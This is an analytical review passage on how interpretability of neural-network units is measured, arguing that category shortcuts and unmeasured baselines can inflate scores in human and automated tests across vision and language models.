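The suggestion that the newest networks are less interpretable than older ones is much less certain. It rests on differences of a few points, and baselines are known for only two networks, with the modern one, ViT-B/32, lower than ResNet-50. If ConvNeXt-B's baseline is also low and GoogLeNet's is closer to ResNet-50's, the apparent decline could disappear. Two baselines are not enough to tell whether the difference between them comes from the transformer design, the network's size or the particular units sampled.

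How to interpret a score of 80% also depends on the baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their scores with the 50% they expected for a "random black box". For ResNet-50, the fairer comparison is with its no-feature baseline of 60%, which its score still clearly exceeds.

Other results in the study need more than one baseline per network. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all seven networks where the researchers tried both kinds of reference image. Correcting that comparison would require a separate baseline for the synthetic trials, because their minimally activating panels are synthetic too. Comparisons between layers also need separate baselines. Scores rose strongly with depth in the two CLIP networks but not in most of the others, and the researchers suggested that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early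 ones. Stronger category cues in later layers could produce the same trend, and a baseline averaged over the whole network would not reveal them.

### Less extreme query images

The researchers also made the task harder for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the reference images but took one query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the other from the corresponding 1st, 5th or 15th. Accuracy with photographs as references fell sharply at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, it dropped almost to chance. Units that had scored well in the ordinary trials did not reliably score better than other units in the harder ones.

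The first step, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a slight increase in difficulty, takes the query down to the 99th percentile. In a set of 1.2 million photographs, that skips about 12,000 that activate the unit more. Even if a unit ranked every goldfish photograph first, they would fill only about 1,200 places. The harder query would then show something else, and a participant looking for a goldfish would have to guess. A dog unit could still have dogs at the 99th and 95th percentiles, because dogs make up about 12% of ImageNet's classes.

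Part of the fall could therefore come from losing the category cue. But the visual feature is also weaker in these queries, and even someone who understood a goldfish unit perfectly would do badly once the goldfish were gone. The researchers defend the harder task on the grounds that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so extreme and less extreme images should reflect similar behaviour. The category of the pictures could still change along the way, though. The experiment does show that people who have seen only extreme examples predict less extreme responses poorly, and no baseline correction would overturn that finding.

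### Category bias and the choice of unit

A ranking can also change because the experimenter tests different units. In the 2026 version of their paper, Colin and colleagues repeated the WordNet-controlled test on VGG16. This older convolutional network classifies 72% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. They chose 80 neurons at random from 11 layers, derived a dictionary element for each, and collected answers from 129 participants.

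| Units tested, with WordNet control | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ResNet-50's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 76.2% (± 1.6) | 77.1% (± 1.6) | −0.9 |
| Dictionary elements | 85.1% (± 1.4) | 81.5% (± 1.5) | +3.6 |

The difference for neurons could easily be due to chance (z = 0.56). ResNet-50's lead for dictionary elements is significant, but the reported p-value of 0.016 is one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.03, which is modest evidence for a reversal that the paper treats as a main result.

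Colin and colleagues attribute the reversal to superposition, the spreading of features over several neurons that makes some units polysemantic. To compare the two networks, they measured how closely each dictionary element d aligns with a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − Σ|dᵢ| / √Σdᵢ²) / (√p − 1)

In a layer of four neurons, an element scores 1 if it uses only one neuron, 0.59 if it uses two equally, and 0 if it uses all four equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically clear difference (z = 6.01). ResNet-50's features thus seem to be spread over more neurons than VGG16's, and testing its neurons one at a time would underrate the network.

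Neurons that respond to several unrelated things pose a separate problem from category bias. If participants score poorly on a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, their low score is accurate for the neuron but may be misleading about the network, which could contain a clear direction for cats. If they score well because the neuron's minimally activating panel shows corn, which they can reject, their high score is misleading even about the neuron. The two problems need different fixes, because participants could still reject the corn if dictionary elements replaced neurons, and matching categories would not separate the cats from the cars.

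Either problem is large enough to change the ranking of two networks this close together. Changing the units moved ResNet-50 from 0.9 points behind VGG16 to 3.6 points ahead. Without the WordNet control, ResNet-50's neurons had scored 78.8%. If VGG16's neurons would have scored 77.1% with or without the control, the control alone turned ResNet-50's 1.7-point lead into a 0.9-point deficit. Colin and colleagues did not test VGG16 without the control, so nobody knows how much category adds to its score.

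### An automated participant

Human trials are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 and covered only a small sample of each network's units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program and scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The program takes the same kind of trial, with nine reference images in each panel, and works as follows:

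1. Measure the similarity f(q, e) between each query q and each reference image e. The researchers used DreamSim, which compares the representations of two images in several vision networks and was tuned to human judgments of similarity.
2. Average the similarities between a query and each panel. Let s(q, E⁺) be the average for the maximally activating panel and s(q, E⁻) the average for the minimally activating one.
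3. Subtract to find which panel the query fits better: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
4. Compare the correct query q⁺ with the wrong one q⁻, and convert the difference into a probability of answering correctly: p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).
5. Average p over 20 trials. The result is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

The constant α sets the program's confidence. The researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 data and obtained 0.16. The printed formula multiplies by α. Since similarities of this kind lie between −1 and 1, that would limit p to about 66%. The paper reports averages as high as 99%, so the program presumably divides by 0.16 instead.

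Rearranging the quantity in step 4 shows what the program rewards:

Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket corresponds to matching and is large when the correct query resembles the maximally activating panel more than the wrong query does. The second corresponds to elimination and is large when the wrong query resembles the minimally activating panel more than the correct query does. The formula weights them equally, so with a divisor of 0.16, the score is 87% whether the first bracket is 0.3 and the second is 0, or the reverse. In the reverse case, the maximally activating images didn't help identify the correct query. The paper describes both strategies as ways to solve the human task.

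### Agreement with people

The automated score predicts human accuracy very well, with a correlation of 0.80 across individual units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each unit has only about 30 human answers. They also used the score to pick the untested units it predicted would be easiest and hardest, 42 of each in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, and gave these to 236 new participants. People did better on the units with high scores than on those with low scores, with a correlation of 0.85.

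The correlation across whole networks is 0.98, but this test is less demanding than it looks. It covers 14 conditions, which include the ordinary trials for all nine networks and the harder trials for two of them. Since the ordinary scores cluster around 80% and the harder ones are much lower, a program can achieve a high correlation largely by predicting lower scores for the harder trials. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, did as well as DreamSim at this level, although their correlations for individual units were only about 0.5 and 0.7.

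None of these correlations can reveal a shortcut that people and the program share. If participants answered every trial from category and never noticed a visual feature, units whose panels show fish and monkeys would get high scores, and units with mixed panels would get low ones. A program that compares whole pictures would also do well on fish-and-monkey trials and poorly on mixed ones. The two sets of scores could then agree almost perfectly without anybody understanding any unit. Testing new units would not help, because people could use the same shortcut on those.

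DreamSim probably picks up category, because some of its networks were trained to match pictures to captions, which mostly name the things in the picture. This may be one reason it predicts human answers better than LPIPS, which uses AlexNet, but DreamSim is also a better measure of similarity in general. An automated score that ignored category might agree less well with the 2023 answers and still be a better measure of understanding.

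Agreement among people has the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking whether different people interpret an explanation alike, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two participants who both think "fish" agree completely, even if the unit responds to scales.

The simpler automated test in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* ignores the minimally activating images, so it cannot answer by elimination. It can still match images by object category, such as a fish with a fish, and the version that compares class labels relies entirely on such matches. The paper also checks this test against human answers, but those answers can reflect the same bias, so agreement with them does not rule it out here either.

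### Conclusions that depend on the automated score

Colin and colleagues quote automated scores of 89.27% for VGG16 and 87.40% for ResNet-50, and write that their own results contradict this order. However, the order reversed only for dictionary elements, whereas the automated scores describe neurons. For neurons, VGG16 was also slightly ahead in the human test, though not significantly. The 1.87-point gap between the automated scores is also small enough that a difference in category cues could explain it.

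Average scores for the 835 networks ranged from about 80% to 91%, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel traced most of the variation between networks to their worst units, since the best units scored around 95% in almost every network. The accuracy model implies that a category cue inflates people's scores most for the least clear units. If the cue affects the program's scores in the same way, the ranking of networks depends mainly on the units whose scores it distorts most.

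The automated score also tended to rise with depth, except for dips near the start and in the last tenth of the network. Category cues could explain the rise, because later layers are usually more class-selective, but they do not easily explain the final dip.

The changes during training are more suggestive. In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 93% after the first pass through the data and then declined, and the later layers gained most from that first pass. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Class selectivity could also explain the pattern. Ranadive and colleagues found that class-selective neurons in ResNet-50 appear in the first few passes and then quickly recede, so the score may have risen and fallen with the category cue. Category cannot fully explain the scores, however,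 because the network scored above chance even before training, when many of its units seemed to respond to colour.

Category may also affect comparisons between neurons and dictionary elements. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary in which only a few elements are active for any image. These raised the average score in one ResNet-50 layer from 85.4% to as much as 92.2%, but helped little in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 91.2%. An element that responds to few images may also respond to few classes, which would make its panels easier to tell apart by category. The human experiments with the WordNet control are better evidence for dictionary elements, because their advantage persisted under that control.

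Newer work has not solved the problem for automated scores. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a "clarity" measure of how easily people can see what a unit's example images have in common, and compares it with human judgments. The measure is computed from semantic representations of the images, so nine images of fish would probably count as clear whether the unit responded to fish, scales or water. It therefore includes the effect of category instead of controlling for it. Colin and colleagues controlled for category in their 2026 comparison of ResNet-50 and VGG16, but the automated scores they compared with the human results had no such control.

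A similar problem occurs in research on text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that the data used to evaluate automated explanations contain structural shortcuts that can inflate the scores, including those used to rank dictionaries. It proposes checks to remove or separate these shortcuts. It shows that such scores can be misleading even without human participants, though it does not address the case of fish and monkeys.

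### What the released answers could show

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*. For each response, the dataset includes the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, along with the query and reference images. About 22,700 answers from the ordinary trials with photographs passed the quality checks. Since each photograph has an ImageNet label, researchers could look for a category effect without recruiting new participants.

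A simple way to start is to measure how far apart the two panels are in WordNet:

D = average distance between images in opposite panels − average distance between images in the same panel

A panel of goldfish opposite a panel of monkeys has a high D, while two similar mixtures of classes have a D near zero. If category helps participants, accuracy should rise with D. But units with a high D might also have clearer visual features, so comparing different units would not settle the matter. Comparing the ten trials of a single unit is more informative, because the unit stays the same while the photographs change. A regression can separate the two comparisons:

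log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ · D̄ + β₂ · (D − D̄) + effects for participant, unit and network

Here D̄ is the unit's average over its ten trials. A clearly positive β₂ would mean that people do better on the same unit when its panels differ more in category. The regression should also include differences in colour and overall appearance, which may vary with category.

WordNet could also replace DreamSim in the automated score. The program would then answer each trial from the labels alone, and the two brackets of its formula would measure the category evidence for matching and for elimination. Trials in which the labels favour the wrong query would be the most revealing, because participants who rely on category should often get them wrong, whereas those who see the visual feature should not. Such trials may be rare for the most class-selective units.

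The dataset is large enough to find a moderate effect overall, but not to measure it precisely in each network. Suppose researchers split the trials into halves with high and low D, and again multiply the variance by 2.5 to allow for clustering by participant and unit. The difference in accuracy between the halves would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points across all nine networks, but about 5 points for any one of them. Comparing trials within units would widen both margins, because much of the variation in D is probably between units. The reanalysis could therefore show that category matters without showing how to rank networks that score within a few points of each other.

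An automated score could help estimate the seven missing baselines. Researchers would compute it on no-feature trials like those Colin and colleagues gave to people, and first check whether it reproduces the human baselines for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. If it did, estimates for the other networks would show whether baselines vary enough to cast doubt on the 2023 conclusions. However, a match on two networks would be limited evidence that the score is reliable on the rest.

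## Test designs that remove the category cue

Category matching and elimination both work only when the queries show different kinds of things. An experimenter can prevent both by making the two queries from the same photograph. Another option is to drop the second query and ask participants to point to the visual feature or describe it. Participants can still use what they know about the main object in the picture, though, so these tests need their own baselines.

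### Two versions of one photograph

If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head in a photograph should lower its activation much more than covering the tail. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can predict such effects. They used Inception V1 and 18 of the units from Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, and made each pair of queries as follows:

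1. Take one of the 20 photographs that activate the unit most, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet's training set.
2. Cover part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square hides about 16% of the picture.
3. Try every position, and keep the version with the highest activation and the version with the lowest.

Participants saw the two versions next to nine reference images and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Both versions showed the same dog, so recognising a dog did not help participants choose. There was also no panel of minimally activating images, so participants could not rule out a version because it resembled them. The researchers also checked whether the reference photographs had the same ImageNet labels as the query photograph, and found little overlap.

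Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference. Everyone answered 18 main trials, without feedback.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% (± 3) |
| Synthetic images | 68% (± 4) |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

The margins are two standard errors, and the paper's results section gives 67% for synthetic images. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the patch that affected the unit most, which showed participants where the visual feature was, but they helped no more than ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

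### Why people beat chance without references

Participants who saw no reference images scored close to 50% in the two-image test but 60% in this one, because the two versions differ in what the square hides. Units in a network that classifies objects often respond to objects, so participants can reasonably guess that covering the dog matters more than covering the sky.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often such guesses are right. Three of the researchers judged which version in each pair hid less of the main object, and always choosing that version gave the right answer 63% of the time. Always choosing the version in which the square covered the plainer area was also right 63% of the time. Combining the three researchers' judgments by majority vote raised the first rule's accuracy to 70%, higher than any group of online participants scored.

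The object rule's overall accuracy of 70% understates how well it works when there is a clear main object. The rule had to guess in the 58 of 180 trials without one, so it must have been right in about 80% of the other 122.

Category knowledge can therefore still influence participants' choices, though less strongly. A participant who decides that a unit detects fish will choose the version that shows more of the fish. That choice is correct if the unit responds to scales but probably wrong if it responds to water. Participants' choices best matched a rule of picking the version that leaves the most eye-catching part of the picture visible, which suggests that many used a cue of this kind.

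### Why the occlusion test is harder

Photographs raised accuracy from about 50% to 92% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, but only from 60% to about 67% here. With the earlier correction, q = (A − b)/(1 − b), participants saw the feature in 84% of trials in Borowski and colleagues' experiment and in 15% to 20% here.

Some of this difference probably comes from losing the category cue, but the new task is harder in other ways. Recognising that a photograph contains the visual feature is not enough, since participants must also work out where the feature is and which square hides more of it. The answer can also be close. The researchers measured how much the two versions differ for the unit:

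relative difference = (a_high − a_low) / a_original

Here a_high and a_low are the activations for the two versions, and a_original is the activation for the uncovered photograph. This difference varied widely between trials, and participants tended to do better when it was larger. It would be small for a texture that fills the whole photograph, because no single square can hide the texture. A square may also cover both a fish's eye and some of its scales, so a correct answer does not show which one the participant had in mind. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit the test's precision.

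The 67% score is therefore not an estimate of how people would have scored on the two-image test without its shortcuts. The useful figure is the gain of 6 to 8 points over having no references, though part of that gain could come from the references helping people decide which object to look for.

### Clicking on the visual feature

Colin and colleagues developed a different test after their control experiment showed that people can pass some two-image trials by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants study one unit's maximally activating images, then click where they expect to find the visual feature in a new photograph. Colin and colleagues call the result localizability.

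The study compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large general collections and are then used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text.

The units were dictionary elements from the final representation of each model. A vision transformer describes every patch of an image with a list of several hundred numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder approximates that list with a few dictionary elements:

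h ≈ Wz + b, with at most 38 nonzero entries in z

Each column of W is one dictionary element, z gives how active each element is in the patch, and b is a constant. Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder per model on all the patches of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The dictionaries had 3,840 elements for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models, ten times the number of entries in h.

A different random starting point would produce a different dictionary. To check whether this affected the results, they trained a second dictionary for each model and looked for close matches between the two. Between 50% and 84% of the elements had a close match, and restricting the analysis to those elements changed a model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

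To find elements with similar functions in all six models, they then grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes and picked one photograph at random from each. For every photograph, they took the three elements that contributed most to the model's prediction of its label, leaving out any element that was active in more than 10% of patches. This gave 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model. Some elements were selected for several photographs, so the number of different elements ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

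This selection makes the comparison between models fairer, but it favours elements that help identify what is in a photograph. These elements probably follow categories more closely than randomly chosen ones would, so category knowledge is more likely to help participants.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the element, nine maximally activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph. A program makes each heatmap by repeatedly hiding random parts of the photograph and recording which parts the activation depends on. The heatmaps improve on the two-image test because they can show whether an element responds to the fish or the water.

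### What counts as chance

The new photograph also has a heatmap, which participants do not see. Let p be the share of its pixels that are no hotter than the one the participant clicked, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels are cooler than the mean, so p_μ = 0.70, and a participant clicks on a pixel hotter than 91% of the pixels. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30, or 0.85. A click on a pixel of exactly average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1.

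Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicked at random would not usually average 0.5. Every value of p is equally likely for a random click, so the expected score is

average for random clicks = 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ

With p_μ = 0.70, random clicks score 0.40 on average. They average 0.5 only when the heatmap's mean equals its median. If a heatmap has a small hot area, the mean usually lies well above the median, and random clicks score lower. The scale therefore gives every model the same reference point, a pixel of average heat, but the score expected from a participant with no knowledge still varies between models.

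### Describing the visual feature

In the second test, semanticity, participants see the same images and heatmaps, write one sentence about what the element represents, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues called this test "nameability" in an earlier abstract.

They scored the descriptions in two ways. The first, plausibility, measures how well the words fit the pictures. A program cuts a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the hottest point of each maximally activating photograph, and CLIP converts the description and the nine squares into vectors:

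plausibility = (1/9) · Σᵢ cos(t, cᵢ)

Here t is the vector for the description, cᵢ is the vector for the i-th square, and the cosine is larger when two vectors point in more similar directions. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Pairing descriptions with squares from other elements gave an average of 0.19, which serves as the chance level.

The second score, agreement, compares the descriptions that different people wrote for the same element. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors. This part of the study covered about 300 elements per model.

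### Results for six models

About 440 people took part. The analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
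| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The table gives localizability as a percentage. ViT-B scored higher than the four similarly sized foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Confidence predicted the other scores poorly, as people were most confident about DINOv2, which scored lowest on localizability and agreement.

ViT-B's lead in the clicking test depends partly on how the researchers make the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks against heatmaps made with another method, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and DINOv3 to 72.4, so the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than ViT-B is therefore fairly strong, but features in DINOv3 and CLIP may be almost as easy to locate as those in ViT-B.

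### How the main object can help again

Neither test offers a second query to reject, so participants can't use the kind of elimination that worked with corn and monkeys. Knowing the category could still help them click in roughly the right place.

In a hypothetical photograph, a fish fills 30% of the picture and every pixel of the fish is hotter than the background. p_μ is again 0.70. A participant who clicks at random on the fish lands between p = 0.70 and p = 1, and scores 0.75 on average. The six models' median scores range from 0.71 to 0.86, so in this example a participant who knew only "fish" would do about as well as real participants did with the weaker models. If the element responded to the water instead, the same participant would score below 0.5.

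How often this happens is unknown, because the study compares participants with the 0.5 reference point and not with someone who always clicks on the main object. The instructions warn participants that the system is not necessarily looking for the main object, and the heatmaps give them a reason to look elsewhere. Both should reduce object clicking, but clicking on the object can still succeed when the visual feature is on it.

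*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a study of text explanations, recommends reporting each score next to the best result of any rule that ignores the explanation. In one set of stored tests, language models had to decide whether marked words in a passage fitted a description. Models given the descriptions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked words reached 0.969 when given the number of marks in the negative examples. The occlusion test also compares poorly by this standard, since the object rule's 70% is at least as good as online participants' best result with reference images. The clicking test has no comparable figure yet.

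### A class name as a description

Descriptions give category knowledge another way back in. Colin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an element that seems to respond to a stingray's eyes:

| Description | Whole photographs | Squares around the hottest point |
|---|---|---|
| "stingray" | 0.312 | 0.261 |
| "stingray's bulging eyes" | 0.312 | 0.290 |

With whole photographs, the class name scores as well as the better description, which is why the researchers used the small squares. In this example, the squares do separate the two. However, the class name still scores 0.261, far above the chance level of 0.19 and close to the models' medians of 0.253 to 0.274, so a participant who wrote only the animal's name would have received a typical score.

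One chosen example does not show how common this is. Using whole photographs instead of squares also made little difference overall, changing no model's median by more than 0.006. Six other image-text models gave broadly similar results, with ViT-B ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP last. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on a quirk of CLIP. But because such models generally learn from captions, all seven could favour class names in the same way.

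A deeper problem is that plausibility is measured only on images that activate the element. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows how measures of this type can fail. It uses WordNet to replace the correct label of a unit in an artificial network with one that is too narrow or too broad, then tests whether a measure detects the change. Recall, the share of a unit's active images that the label fits, passed the test for 93% of units when the label was too narrow and for none when it was too broad. Replacing "goldfish" with "animal" doesn't lower recall, because "animal" fits every image that "goldfish" fits, and recall doesn't count the inactive images, such as those of dogs, that "animal" also fits.

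Plausibility differs from recall because CLIP gives some credit for precise wording, as the stingray example shows. But like recall, it can fail to detect that a description is too broad. A description that fits all nine squares can also fit thousands of images that leave the element inactive. Agreement between people does not reveal such errors either, because they can all make the same one.

Neither score can tell elements that really code categories from those for which the class name is only a convenient label.

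### The link with human categories

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why people find some models easier to interpret. One was coarse semantic alignment, or how closely a model matches human judgments of which things are broadly alike. For example, people consider a buffalo more like a spider than like grass. They measured alignment with THINGS, a dataset of human similarity judgments about objects. Across the six models, alignment correlated with localizability at ρ = 0.84, and with both plausibility and agreement at ρ = 0.85.

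Fine-grained alignment, such as judging how similar two butterfly species look, showed no such relationship. Its correlations with the three scores ranged from −0.47 to 0.26. The researchers conclude that people understand a model's features better when the model organises the visual world into the broad categories people use.

A category shortcut would produce the same pattern, though this is an inference that the study does not test. If a model's elements follow human categories, participants will more often do well by clicking on the fish or writing "fish", even when the element responds to the scales. Coarse alignment would then affect performance, and fine-grained alignment would have little influence, as in the results. The same results would follow from the researchers' explanation, or if the elements really code categories and participants are right about them.

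It may also favour the two supervised models. They learned from labels, so their elements may match nameable categories particularly well. Part of their lead over the foundation models could then come from categories being useful in the test, though this is also an inference.

Another result counts somewhat against the shortcut. Localizability correlated strongly with locality, a measure of how concentrated an element's heatmaps are (ρ = 0.91). If an element responds only to a fish's eye, someone who clicks anywhere on the fish will usually miss, so object clicking should do badly on the most concentrated elements. But locality may mostly separate elements that respond to objects from those that respond to whole scenes, in which case object clicking would do better on elements with high locality. The researchers acknowledge that, with six models, they cannot easily separate the effects of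 properties that vary together.

Six models is also a small sample for any correlation. The paper calls these figures Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. But with six models and no ties, the only possible Spearman values near 0.84 are 0.83 and 0.89, so the published figures may be ordinary Pearson correlations, which one unusual model can dominate. A rank correlation of 0.83 would have an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.06, and the paper reports more than 30 correlations. On a second dataset, of coarse judgments, the corresponding values were 0.71, 0.6 and 0.6, none of them significant. The link with human categories is plausible, but it needs to be tested on more models before anyone relies heavily on it.

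### Distractors that resemble the target

A test can also keep two queries if the wrong one, the distractor, closely resembles the right one. The WordNet control tried to find such distractors using labels. A newer approach uses the network's own measure of similarity instead.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, applied this design to dictionary elements from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They used two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet. The two images in a pair had to be more similar in the network's representation than 99% of random pairs, and one had to activate the element less than 15% as strongly as the other. For each combination of network and dataset, they tested 1,000 elements with five pairs each.

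The participant was GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, and it had to choose the image with the higher activation. These are its results for DINOv3, where guessing would give 50%:

| Evidence about the element | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Maximally activating images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
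| Maximally and minimally activating images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Both, with redrawn images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

In the bird collections, "bird" describes both queries, so participants cannot use it to choose between them. Accuracy with maximally activating images is 7 to 10 points lower for birds and cars than for ImageNet. The loss of broad categories may explain part of that gap, but each dataset had its own dictionary, and elements that learn to distinguish birds may respond to subtler details, which could also lower accuracy.

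Only about one in 1,000 random ImageNet pairs comes from the same class, but one in 100 meets the similarity rule. Most pairs that meet the rule must therefore come from different classes, such as goldfish and tench, so a judge who recognises goldfish may still be able to choose by class.

Minimally activating images raised accuracy by about 6 points for birds and cars, but by only 2 for ImageNet. This bears on the old question of whether people learn something from such images or only use them to eliminate a query. When every image shows a bird, nobody can reject a query for being a bird, so the gain must come from finer differences. These could be the visual feature itself, but also species, colour or pose. The result supports the view that minimally activating images can be informative, at least for a language model.

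The redrawn images in the last row attack the remaining ambiguity directly. Gu and colleagues changed how active one element was in a patch and had a decoder draw the result:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Here w is the element's direction, z is its original activation in the patch, and γ scales that activation up or down. For one bird element, the example photographs suggested that it might represent pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Turning the element up made the tail whiter, which favours the colour interpretation. On average, the redrawn images raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points for birds and cars and slightly lowered it for ImageNet. The images are also imperfect evidence, because when the researchers fed them back into the network, the element changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

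The study gives a further reason for caution about plausibility scores. GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the descriptions for 200 elements from one bird collection. As it saw more evidence, accuracy with its descriptions rose from 62.9% to about 67%, but their CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204. A measure that barely changes when descriptions improve could easily miss the difference between "fish" and "scales".

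### The effect of harder examples in text

Studies of language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same element against easy and hard negative examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for eight language models. One model writes a description of a dictionary element, and another uses it to predict which passages activate the element. The easy negatives are random passages that leave the element inactive. The hard negatives also leave it inactive but activate another element with a similar direction, so they are more likely to share the tested element's subject matter.

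The score is the probability that the predicting model ranks an active passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For randomly chosen elements, the score fell from 0.753 to 0.677 in GPT-2 and from 0.833 to 0.675 in Gemma-2-9B. It also fell in the other six models, and in all eight when the model that wrote the descriptions and the model that tested them swapped roles.

With hard negatives instead of easy ones, Gemma-2-9B lost almost half of its margin over chance and all of its 0.08 lead over GPT-2. The choice of negatives can therefore change how models compare as well as lower every score, much as the no-feature baselines suggest for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

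*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar design to study how training for conversation changes a language model. Its negative examples are inactive passages that a sentence-comparison program rates as close in meaning to the active ones. The paper calls this strictly harder than using random passages, but does not report how much the scores would differ.

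These results show that random negatives can make descriptions look more precise than they are. They do not measure how much people rely on category in vision tests, because the judges were language models and the material was text. Similar distractors can also give unfairly low scores to elements that do code a category, just as two fish queries do for the fish unit.

The designs differ mainly in which cue they leave behind:

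| Design | Cue removed | Cue left | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two covered versions of one photograph | Category difference between the queries | How much of the main object is visible | How well people predict which part of a photograph drives the unit; compare it with the score without references |
| Clicking on a new photograph | Second query to reject | Position of the main object | How close people come to the area that activates the unit |
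| Describing in words | Second query to reject | Name of the main object | How well the words fit the maximally activating images, or how far people agree |
| Distractors that resemble the target | Broad category | Narrower category, colour and pose | How well a judge separates similar images or passages that differ in activation |
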